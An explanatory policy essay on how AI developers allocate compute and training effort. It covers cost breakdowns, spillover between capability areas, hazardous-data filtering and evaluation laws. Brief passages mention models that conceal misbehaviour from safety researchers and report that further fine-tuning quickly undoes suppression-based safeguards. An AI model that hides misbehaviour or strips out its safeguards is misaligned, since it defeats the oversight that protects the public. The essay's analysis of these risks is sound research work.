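# Governing how AI developers allocate compute and training effort

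## What AI developers allocate and why outsiders want a say

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, that train large AI models and sell access to them. Their main physical resource is compute, the work that AI chips do, measured in operations (FLOP), chip-hours or money. A developer splits its compute between answering customers' requests and developing new models, and divides the development share among experiments, large training runs and safety work. It makes similar choices about data, training tasks and staff time, which together with compute make up its training effort. How it divides these resources is its allocation, which influences what the next models can do, how soon they arrive and how well people can control them.

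Until recently, allocation interested investors more than governments. In September 2026, one large developer, Anthropic, began publishing figures on how it divides its compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which contains the first of these figures, argues that the public, third parties and governments need better visibility into AI development. Several tools, some in use and others only proposed, could influence allocation. Governments can require tests, restrict particular kinds of training, or pay for work that companies neglect. Companies can pledge a share of their resources to safety, or commit in advance to move resources once their models reach a certain level of ability.

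### Where the compute goes

A new model starts with experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which researchers generate and rank ideas, design and run tests, and analyse the results. Most tests are training runs smaller than the final one, which show whether a change to the algorithm or the data helps before the company commits to an expensive run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also includes generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases in this exploratory work.

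Next, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Developers track its progress through the pretraining loss, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. A lower loss means better prediction. The raw model can continue a passage but does not yet behave as an assistant.

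In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. Reinforcement learning is the main part of post-training, which is everything a developer does to refine a model after pretraining. It matters especially to anyone who wants to steer AI development, because developers choose the practice tasks by capability area, meaning a family of tasks such as coding, biology or forecasting. Practice in one area can also improve performance in another, which makes it harder to raise one ability alone.

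Inference means running a trained model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) separates external inference, which serves customers through apps and programming interfaces, from internal inference, which covers evaluations, coding agents that staff use, and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Company accounts that report "inference" may therefore cover different activities.

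Safety work has the least settled definition. It can include tests for dangerous abilities, research into whether models conceal misbehaviour, and classifiers that watch customer traffic for misuse. Dean and Larsen put those classifiers in a separate category, outside research. A company that counted them as safety work would report a larger safety share without changing what it does.

### How large each part is

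Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, produced the best-known breakdown, which covers OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Press reports based on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors put that year's costs at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D), compared with $1.8 billion for inference.

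R&D thus took about 74 percent of the total. The two-year assumption has little effect on this share, since a three-year schedule would, by the same reasoning, put research compute at $3 billion and raise the R&D share to 77 percent. Two larger weaknesses are that the investor documents date from September 2024, which makes the last quarter a projection, and that the inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

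Epoch then asked how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, the runs that directly produced released models. For GPT-4.5 it worked from the hardware, estimating 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives about $130 million and multiplying the three high ones about $1.2 billion, which shows how loose such an estimate is. For the other models Epoch started from the number of operations and converted it into money. Denain and Wu later wrote the conversion out:

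cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. At 30 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the low end of Epoch's range for GPT-4o, needs about 9.4 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $19 million.

The final runs together cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. One company in one year is thin evidence, so Denain and Wu also examined the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated that final runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends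 heavily on a single video model whose cost they could estimate only to within a factor of ten. They also caution that they measured spending rather than computing operations, and that experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of operations than of spending because they tend to leave chips idle more often.

Even with those caveats, the finding means that a rule counting only the compute behind a finished model covers a small part of what the developer spent on making it. Such a rule leaves out the exploratory work in which researchers find out what to train next.

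Newer figures suggest that the balance between research and customers can shift quickly. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. R&D's share had fallen, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Better data on Anthropic is now available in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the research column contains the outlet's own estimates.

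| Developer and period | Training, research and internal use | Serving paying customers | Research side as share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | roughly half | roughly half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | at least 66% |

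The rows are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's research column includes all internal use of its Claude models and a small remainder goes to free access. Even so, OpenAI appears to have moved towards customers and Anthropic towards research. The technology does not seem to fix the ratio of research to customer use, so a company, or somebody with influence over it, could choose a different one.

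### Three questions about allocation

An invented lab makes it easier to keep the choices apart. It has 1,000 units of compute a year and divides them as follows.

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 400 |
| Experiments | 250 |
| Pretraining | 150 |
| Reinforcement learning | 150 |
| Safety work | 50 |

The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple. Pretraining and reinforcement learning take half of the 600 units that do not go to customers. That share is far above Epoch's estimates for final runs, so these two lines are meant to include large runs for models the lab never releases.

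Public debate about allocation often runs together three different questions, and a change that answers one of them may leave the others untouched.

**Between capability areas.** Suppose 90 of the 150 units of reinforcement learning go to coding tasks, and the lab moves 30 of those to forecasting. Its models may become better at forecasting and somewhat worse at coding than they would otherwise have been. Every line in the table stays the same, so an outsider who saw only the table would not know about the change.

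**Between capability and safety work.** If the lab moves 50 units from experiments to safety, safety work doubles and experiments shrink by a fifth. But it is hard to decide which work counts as safety and which as capability. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track what improves capabilities, and propose to err towards counting doubtful work as capability work. Anthropic similarly counted work that advanced both equally as capability work when it reported that safety took about 6 percent of its AI research compute in one sample week of July 2026 (The Indian Express, *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*). The share also depends on what the total includes. The invented lab can truthfully claim to spend 5 percent of its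 compute on safety, or 8.3 percent if it leaves out the compute used to serve customers.

The lab might shift compute **between internal research and products**, for example by moving 100 units from experiments to serving customers. The next model would probably arrive later, more people could use the current one, and safety work would stay at 50 units. Research and products also overlap, because developers can train on some of what passes between customers and models. Dean and Larsen put that part of customer traffic in a separate category because it helps improve capabilities.

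A policy aimed at slowing research can therefore succeed without adding anything to safety, and a lab can keep a safety pledge while shifting its training from medicine to cyber attack. Growth creates a further problem, because if the lab doubles its compute and keeps every share constant, safety work rises from 50 to 100 units, but the experiments and training runs it has to keep up with grow from 550 to 1,100.

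### Who decides, and what drives the default

Allocation decisions happen at several levels. Executives set the outer limit when they sign contracts for capacity, which Anthropic buys 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. Google and Meta must first divide chips between their AI labs and other uses, such as cloud customers and recommender systems. Epoch AI's first guess is that each lab gets about half of its parent company's compute. Someone within each lab then divides the capacity among teams, but outsiders mostly don't know whether research leads, a compute committee or the chief executive makes the final decision. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

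The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic for the indefinite future through a special class of share. Outsiders who want Anthropic to allocate its compute or training effort differently therefore have to persuade, pay or compel a small group of people.

Those people have a financial reason to give compute both to customers, who bring in revenue now, and to research, which a company expects to bring in revenue later. A surge in customer demand can take chips away from research at short notice. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, relays a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company borrowed compute from its research division when a new image feature brought a rush of users to ChatGPT in March 2025. Anthropic says that customers want more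 compute than it has, but it still kept about two thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

Competition gives AI developers more reason to do research but less time to do it. As thezvi reads the S-1, Anthropic claims that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to automate its own research, and that it will not slow down unilaterally. Competition can also change the kind of training a company favours. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5's, and Epoch AI thinks strong market pressure probably discouraged the company from taking the time for a larger effort.

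How easily answers can be checked also influences what developers train for, though less visibly. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a computer can score millions of programs by running tests, or millions of mathematics answers by comparing results, at little cost. A forecast about next year's elections takes a year to grade, and experts may disagree about whether policy advice was good. Other things being equal, a developer will get more measurable improvement per unit of compute from coding than from forecasting, regardless of their value to society. Chan and colleagues see a related problem for safety research, which may be harder to speed up than capability research because models that hide misbehaviour make it difficult to tell whether safety is improving.

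### Why the order of arrival matters

Revenue, competition and ease of checking are not necessarily connected to public safety, and people outside the company bear much of the harm if a model helps someone build a weapon. One response is to slow down all AI development, and another is to change which work developers do first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this second idea differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He argued that even if humanity cannot permanently stop a dangerous technology, it may be able to delay it and speed up technologies that protect against it. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They recommended influencing the relative timing of technologies to make use of the ways they reduce one another's risks, and distinguished three kinds of protective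 technology. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm it can do, and substitutes deliver a similar benefit at lower risk. Low-emission energy, which many governments have promoted ahead of fossil fuels, is a familiar substitute.

Chan and colleagues give the example of good AI forecasting systems, which might help authorities predict when and how an attacker would use a chemical or biological weapon. If forecasting improves before models can give serious help with such weapons, society has stronger defences when the danger arrives. For the invented lab, this would be a reason to move some reinforcement learning from a risky area to forecasting, even if the lab's total compute stays the same. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, applies similar reasoning to automated AI research. It proposes that once this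 research crosses a specified risk threshold, incentives should move compute and talent towards serving users and building applications, or towards making further automation safer and society more resilient.

The obvious objection is that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will protect. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and that by the time they are clear, it has become hard to change. AI makes this problem worse because many of its abilities have more than one use. A system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them. Whether a technology protects can remain disputed even after decades of experience with it. Scholars still disagree about whether the spread of nuclear weapons made war less likely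 through deterrence, as Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981, or more dangerous.

The objection is strong against ambitious plans to rank whole fields of research, but weaker in narrower cases. A classifier that blocks requests for help with pathogens has few offensive uses, and a lab can finish it before releasing the model that makes it necessary. For software flaws, Chan and colleagues suggest asking whether defenders can put the ability to use before attackers obtain it, which depends as much on who gets access first as on what the lab trains. A lab that makes no predictions and pursues revenue and easily scored tasks still produces technologies in some order, and there is no particular reason to expect that order to be safe. Someone who proposes a change therefore needs good grounds for preferring one order over another in a specific case. That is easier than predicting technology in general,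 though it may still be too hard for many dual-use abilities.

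## How far moving training effort changes what a model can do

An argument for developing some AI abilities before others is useful in practice only if developers can build those abilities separately. In a short working note, Forethought, a research group concerned with the arrival of very capable AI, favors restricting systems that can do AI research, which it regards as the most worrying ability, and encouraging systems for forecasting, policy analysis and reaching agreements. This plan would fail if training a model on forecasting made it almost as good at AI research as direct training does. If the two abilities had nothing in common, a developer could choose nearly any mixture of them. In experiments so far, most pairs of areas fall between these extremes, and how much training in one area improves the other depends on the training method and the starting model as well as on the areas.

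### A linear model of spillover

Spillover is improvement in one capability area caused by training aimed at another. In the simplest model, one unit of effort raises ability in its own area by 1 and ability in another area by r. If a lab spends a units on area A and b units on area B, then:

ability in A = a + r × b

ability in B = b + r × a

Moving one unit of effort from A to B lowers ability in A by one point directly and raises it by r through spillover, so it falls by 1 − r overall. Ability in B rises by the same amount. The two abilities sum to (1 + r) × (a + b), which depends only on total effort, so in this model moving effort between areas never makes the lab's AI models better or worse overall.

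The hypothetical lab in the previous section spent 90 units of reinforcement learning on coding. Suppose it also spent 10 on forecasting, and now moves 30 units from coding to forecasting.

| Spillover | Coding before | Coding after | Forecasting before | Forecasting after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 98 | 92 | 82 | 88 |
| r = 0.2 | 92 | 68 | 28 | 52 |

The same decision shifts each ability by 6 points when spillover is strong and by 24 when it is weak. In the model, spillover also sets a floor on coding ability. If the lab stops coding practice and puts all 100 units into forecasting, coding ability is still 100 × r, or r times forecasting ability. At r = 0.8, coding remains at four fifths of the level of forecasting, which is a problem for any ban defined by capability.

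The model has only two areas, gives spillover the same strength in both directions, and does not allow training in one area to damage another. It also leaves out thresholds, although a small gain may matter greatly if it takes an AI model past the point where an amateur can use it to do harm.

The calculation also leaves out diminishing returns, which change the advice. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to test scores during reinforcement learning and found that, over a limited range, scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. Each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points until the gains level off. In the invented lab, moving 30 units takes about 0.6 of a doubling from coding and gives forecasting two doublings. If the same pattern holds there, a neglected area can gain far more than a well-funded one loses, even before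 counting spillover.

### Why good models tend to be good at everything

Test scores are the first place to look for r. Developers and outside organisations score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking rule. A model's rank in mathematics is usually close to its rank in coding, which we would not expect if abilities were independent. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across the benchmarks it compared, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

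Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores a century ago. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. Psychologists measure it with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many scores at once. A common factor is a hidden quantity on which all the tests depend.

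Three analyses of this kind have found a dominant common factor in AI models' benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounts for about half the variation in scores, and every benchmark contributes to it positively. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75 percent for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which uses a leaderboard captured in July 2026, reports 79.4 percent for the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. These percentages don't show a trend, because they come from different methods and samples.

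These correlations would appear even with no spillover, so they don't prove that spillover is strong. Suppose r is zero and every developer doubles its effort in both coding and mathematics each year. Newer models will beat older ones at both, so the two sets of scores will rise together even though practice in one area never helped the other. Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives everything, and the "contingent" world, where developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both.

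Zhu tried to remove the part of the correlation that comes from general progress over time. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the common factor. After he adjusted every benchmark for date, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the uncertainty range for this drop includes zero. The adjustment also removes real improvement, since later models have better data and methods.

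He then asked whether one general score was enough to predict a model's result on a benchmark left out of the calculation. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, the general score alone accounted for 77 percent of the variation. Adding further factors cut the typical prediction error by about 9 percent under the statistical methods that fitted best, but under another family of methods the general score alone predicted better. This suggests that there is some structure beyond the general score, but it is small and hard to measure.

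Part of that structure comes from a company's own choice. Models score high on the second component in Epoch AI's analysis if they are good at agentic tasks, which take many steps using software tools, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and without similar investment in mathematics its models were not exceptional there. Epoch AI treats this as mild evidence for the contingent world, but concedes that the second component is only borderline significant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the single-number scale behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, also gives examples of specialised models that the scale describes badly.

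### What happens when only the training changes

To find out whether training in one area changes what a model can do in others, a researcher has to start with a single model, train it in one area and test it in the others. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Huan, Li and colleagues (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems only. This is a raw model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 percent on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and from 42.6 to 57.7 percent on graduate-level science questions. Its ability to follow instructions hardly changed.

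Huan and colleagues also trained the same raw model on the same problems by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions. The better of the two resulting models scored 85.0 percent on MATH500, close to the 87.8 percent from reinforcement learning, but its coding score fell to 21.9 and its instruction-following score fell from 69.2 to 42.3. Two labs could therefore report the same effort and similar gains in one area, yet produce models that perform very differently in others. The researchers also surveyed more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that had succeeded in mathematics failed to carry their gains into other fields.

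Cheng, Huang and colleagues later used the same raw model and set of problems again, and added a second model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The table gives some of their scores, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
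| Contest programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Tool use (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Refusal accuracy (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

For Qwen, coding gained half as many points as mathematics, which would put r near 0.5, while tool use lost points, which would require a negative r. For Gemma, several of the signs are reversed. These ratios are only illustrations, because points on different tests are not equivalent, but no single value of r could fit both columns.

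The two experiments also give reason to be wary of large reported gains. Huan and colleagues measured the raw Qwen model at 10.7 percent on the planning test and 65.4 percent after training, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured the same raw model at 54.3 percent. Most of the gain in the first experiment probably came from differences in how the two teams prompted and scored the raw model, rather than from spillover.

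Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the mixed results through strategies. A model can attack a problem in several ways, for instance by searching every case or by simplifying the algebra first, and reinforcement learning changes how often it picks each one. In the limiting case of their theory, the trained model keeps only the strategies that training supported most strongly and chooses among them in their old proportions. Its chance of picking a valid strategy on a new task is then:

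P(supported and valid) ÷ P(supported)

where both probabilities refer to the model before training. Say the raw model meets a coding problem and picks strategy X half the time, Y 30 percent of the time and Z 20 percent, and only Y and Z can solve it. It picks a valid strategy in 50 percent of attempts. If mathematics training supports X and Y, the figure falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5 percent. If training supports Y and Z, it rises to 100 percent, and if training supports X alone, it falls to zero. The theory rests on simplifying assumptions, but it gives a reason why the same mathematics problems could help one model and harm another: the two began with different habits.

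Whether a model benefits from training in other areas depends on the skill being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six areas at a time. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science after training in other areas, but they needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, tables and simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do without running it). The team suspects that the models had already learned a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning brought it out.

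In their comparison of finished models, two mathematics-focused models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base scored about 90 percent on MATH500 and about 1 percent on a type of logic puzzle. A model that the team trained on all six areas, including puzzles of that type, scored 86 percent on MATH500 and 45 percent on the puzzles. Here a different allocation of training produced a different set of abilities, with a modest drop in mathematics performance.

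Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, agree that areas differ in how much training on them helps others, but disagree about which ones help. In their experiments with small models, practice on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while the same amount of practice on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. Mathematics, the usual subject of reinforcement learning experiments, was among the areas that helped others least. Difficulty also matters. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept mainly the harder mathematics problems, the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but the score on an easy coding test fell from 82.3 to 73.1. An outsider who knew only that the lab had trained on mathematics could not have predicted these changes.

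Gains also spill over more easily from open-ended conversation to tasks with checkable answers than the other way round. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on these two kinds of task, using a separate reward model to score the conversational replies. Training on conversation improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Rewarding correct answers brought only limited gains in open-ended tasks, whichever prompts were used. IFP says that growth in AI capabilities could be limited if gains in checkable work do not carry over to messy real-world tasks. Training models on coding may therefore not make them better at forecasting or policy advice.

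Nearly all of these experiments used models far smaller than those of the leading developers, and trained them briefly. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) is a recent exception. It reports further reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. After training on 1,700 coding tasks, the model improved on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. On one of them, made up of software projects that take hours to build, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. A comparison of its work before and after the training suggested that the model already had most of the subject knowledge it needed and learned little more, but became better at carrying a task through to the end. This ability could help with almost any long task, including AI research, and it is hard to see how a developer would confine it to approved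 areas.

### Withholding knowledge

Subject knowledge seems easier to confine. The clearest example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which was trained only on Go, was superhuman at it and could do nothing else. Developers can still build such systems where a narrow tool is enough. But as Epoch AI notes, general language models overtook the specialised programs that had dominated language processing, and a developer that wants an assistant that can discuss most subjects has to train it on text about most subjects.

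A developer can still leave some text out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone cause a biological disaster. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to the hazard. The filter first searched for listed terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them, which covered more than 90 percent of the collection. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then determined which of the remaining documents to exclude. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing operations needed for training.

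To avoid testing dangerous instructions directly, O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a multiple-choice test on related but harmless biology. The filtered models knew much less of this material than the unfiltered one, and the team observed no loss in unrelated abilities. Even the stronger filter, which dropped every document the term search flagged, removed only about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In the linear model's terms, spillover from the rest of the text into this knowledge was low, because training on general text does not teach a model the particular facts in a specialist paper.

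Even without filtering, the strongest models tested answered only about half the questions correctly, on a test where guessing gives a quarter. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that a much stronger model might work out some of the missing material from the biology that remains. The method is also hard to extend to abilities made up of general skills. Someone who wanted to keep a model from doing AI research could remove papers on machine learning, but examples of the programming, statistics and persistence that the work requires would remain throughout the training data.

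### Whether later training restores what a developer withheld

Forethought says one risk of its proposal is that third parties might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). The risk is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer decides who may train it further and on what.

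How easily a withheld ability can be restored depends on how the developer withheld it. Protection is weak if the model has the knowledge and has only learned to refuse or suppress it. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing methods of this kind. Their own models, which had the subject filtered out of their training data, resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about it. That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the text originally used to train the models, and the experiment does not establish how a well-funded group would fare with more.

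A filtered model can still use the missing information if somebody supplies it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second kind of safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with supplied information. They recommend filtering as one of several safeguards.

Leaving an area out of reinforcement learning probably gives the weakest protection. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues let the raw Qwen model try each problem of a 2024 mathematics competition once, it solved 16 percent. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 90 percent at least once. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the one-attempt score, to 33 percent, but slightly reduced the share of problems that the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. For this kind of task, training mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already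 solve. A developer that omits such training leaves the ability in the model, and anyone with the weights and a modest set of practice tasks could bring it out. On a planning puzzle that was much harder for the raw model, training did widen the range of problems it could solve, from 34 to 51 percent, so omitting training may limit a model more in areas where it learned less from pretraining.

### Safety research that also raises capability

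Spillover also complicates the choice between capability and safety work. Much safety research tries to make models do what people want, which also makes them more useful. The standard example is training on human judgements of a model's answers. Researchers developed it partly to align models with their users' wishes, and it helped turn raw text predictors into products.

In a 2024 paper called *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability. They found that many of the safety scores largely rose and fell with capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as safety progress. *Safetywashing* argues that safety researchers should concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

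Later results fit that division. One of Zhu's twelve benchmarks penalises models for making up answers. Many people would count avoiding made-up answers as a safety property, and models that did well on this benchmark tended to do well on all the others. The conversation training in *Where and What to Reward?* raised scores in mathematics and coding. It used reward models, which developers also use to teach models to give answers people approve of. A company that counted such training as safety work would also be making its models more capable.

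In the experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, however, mathematics training made both models less accurate at refusing harmful requests, by 7.7 points in Qwen and 1.2 in Gemma. O'Brien and colleagues did not report any general gain in ability from filtering hazardous text. Safety work of this kind does not happen by itself as models improve, and capability training may undo some of it. An increase in a company's safety share is therefore most informative about safety when the company spends it on work that capability teams would not have done anyway.

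Safety research that also makes models more capable can still be valuable. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt a method that makes models more honest as well as more useful. But such a method does less to change the order in which abilities and safeguards arrive, because it advances both.

### Which allocation choices matter most

If the common factor reflects even moderate spillover, a lab's total spending on research and training is the decision with the widest effect. Cutting it would hold back nearly every ability, including the protective ones. Moving training effort between neighbouring areas with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, probably changes least, because models use much of the same knowledge and many of the same habits in both.

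Two ways of changing a model's mixture of abilities have better support than the others. At small scale, removing hazardous text from pretraining has reduced a specific kind of knowledge without visible loss elsewhere. Adding practice in a neglected area has produced large gains where the raw model had little relevant ability, as with the logic puzzles, and diminishing returns suggest that the first units of effort help the most. Forecasting may be such an area, but none of the experiments above trained a model on it, so its r with coding or AI research is unknown.

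Holding back AI research ability looks much harder. IFP divides AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. Software engineering is a major commercial use of these models and draws on habits they easily pick up from other training. Research taste is open-ended and slow to score, so a developer might be able to leave it undertrained for longer. But practice at other open-ended judgements, including the forecasting and policy analysis that Forethought wants to encourage, could also improve it.

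## Evaluation requirements and the effort they attract or deter

Governments have mostly let developers decide how to divide their training effort. Government rules take effect later, when a model shows an ability that worries officials. An evaluation requirement obliges a developer to test a model for stated properties and attaches consequences to the result. This makes some choices more burdensome than others without requiring anyone to move training effort from one area to another. Allocation changes only if the developer finds it less burdensome to train differently than to respond in some other way.

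### How a test changes a developer's choices

Whoever writes an evaluation requirement first chooses a test, such as one for whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. They then set a capability threshold, the level of tested ability at which the developer or regulator must act, and decide what that action must be. A developer whose model is approaching the threshold can train it less in that area, add safeguards, release it only to selected customers, or keep it for internal use.

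Suppose the invented lab expects its next model to earn $100 million and estimates the cost of each response. All figures are hypothetical and in millions of dollars.

| Response | If the tested ability is cyber attack | If the tested ability is pathogen knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Train less in the area | 40 | 1 |
| Add safeguards | 15 | 5 |
| Release only to vetted customers | 60 | 60 |
| Keep the model internal | 90 | 90 |

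Much of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks comes from its coding ability, which customers pay for, so a lab that trained less to limit one would also limit the other and lose revenue. Pathogen knowledge earns little, and O'Brien and colleagues showed that a developer can cheaply filter much of it out of the training text. The same rule therefore leads the lab to add safeguards against cyber attacks but to train less on pathogens.

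A regulator can change the lab's choice by requiring better safeguards. If acceptable protection against cyber misuse cost $45 million, training less would become the cheapest response. But the regulator must be able to tell good safeguards from poor ones, or the lab will keep choosing the $15 million safeguards.

The cost of keeping the model internal depends on what the lab would do with it. If the model speeds up the lab's own research, that gain offsets some of the lost sales, and a rule that applies only at release gives the lab a reason to keep its most capable model to itself. Labs can also respond in ways the table leaves out, such as running weak tests if they do their own testing or raising the threshold if they set it themselves.

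### What current laws require

The main laws leave developers considerable freedom over both tests and thresholds.

| Rule | What the developer must assess | What can follow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models | Orders to reduce risk, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
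| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks, against criteria the company sets | The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, against thresholds the company sets | Whatever the company's published framework promises; civil penalties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California, with a new state office that can make rules | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
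| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus yearly outside audits | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits follow in 2028 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories also agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during training, and to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. The Code comes closer than the other rules in the table to affecting training itself,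 but each company decides what risk is acceptable.

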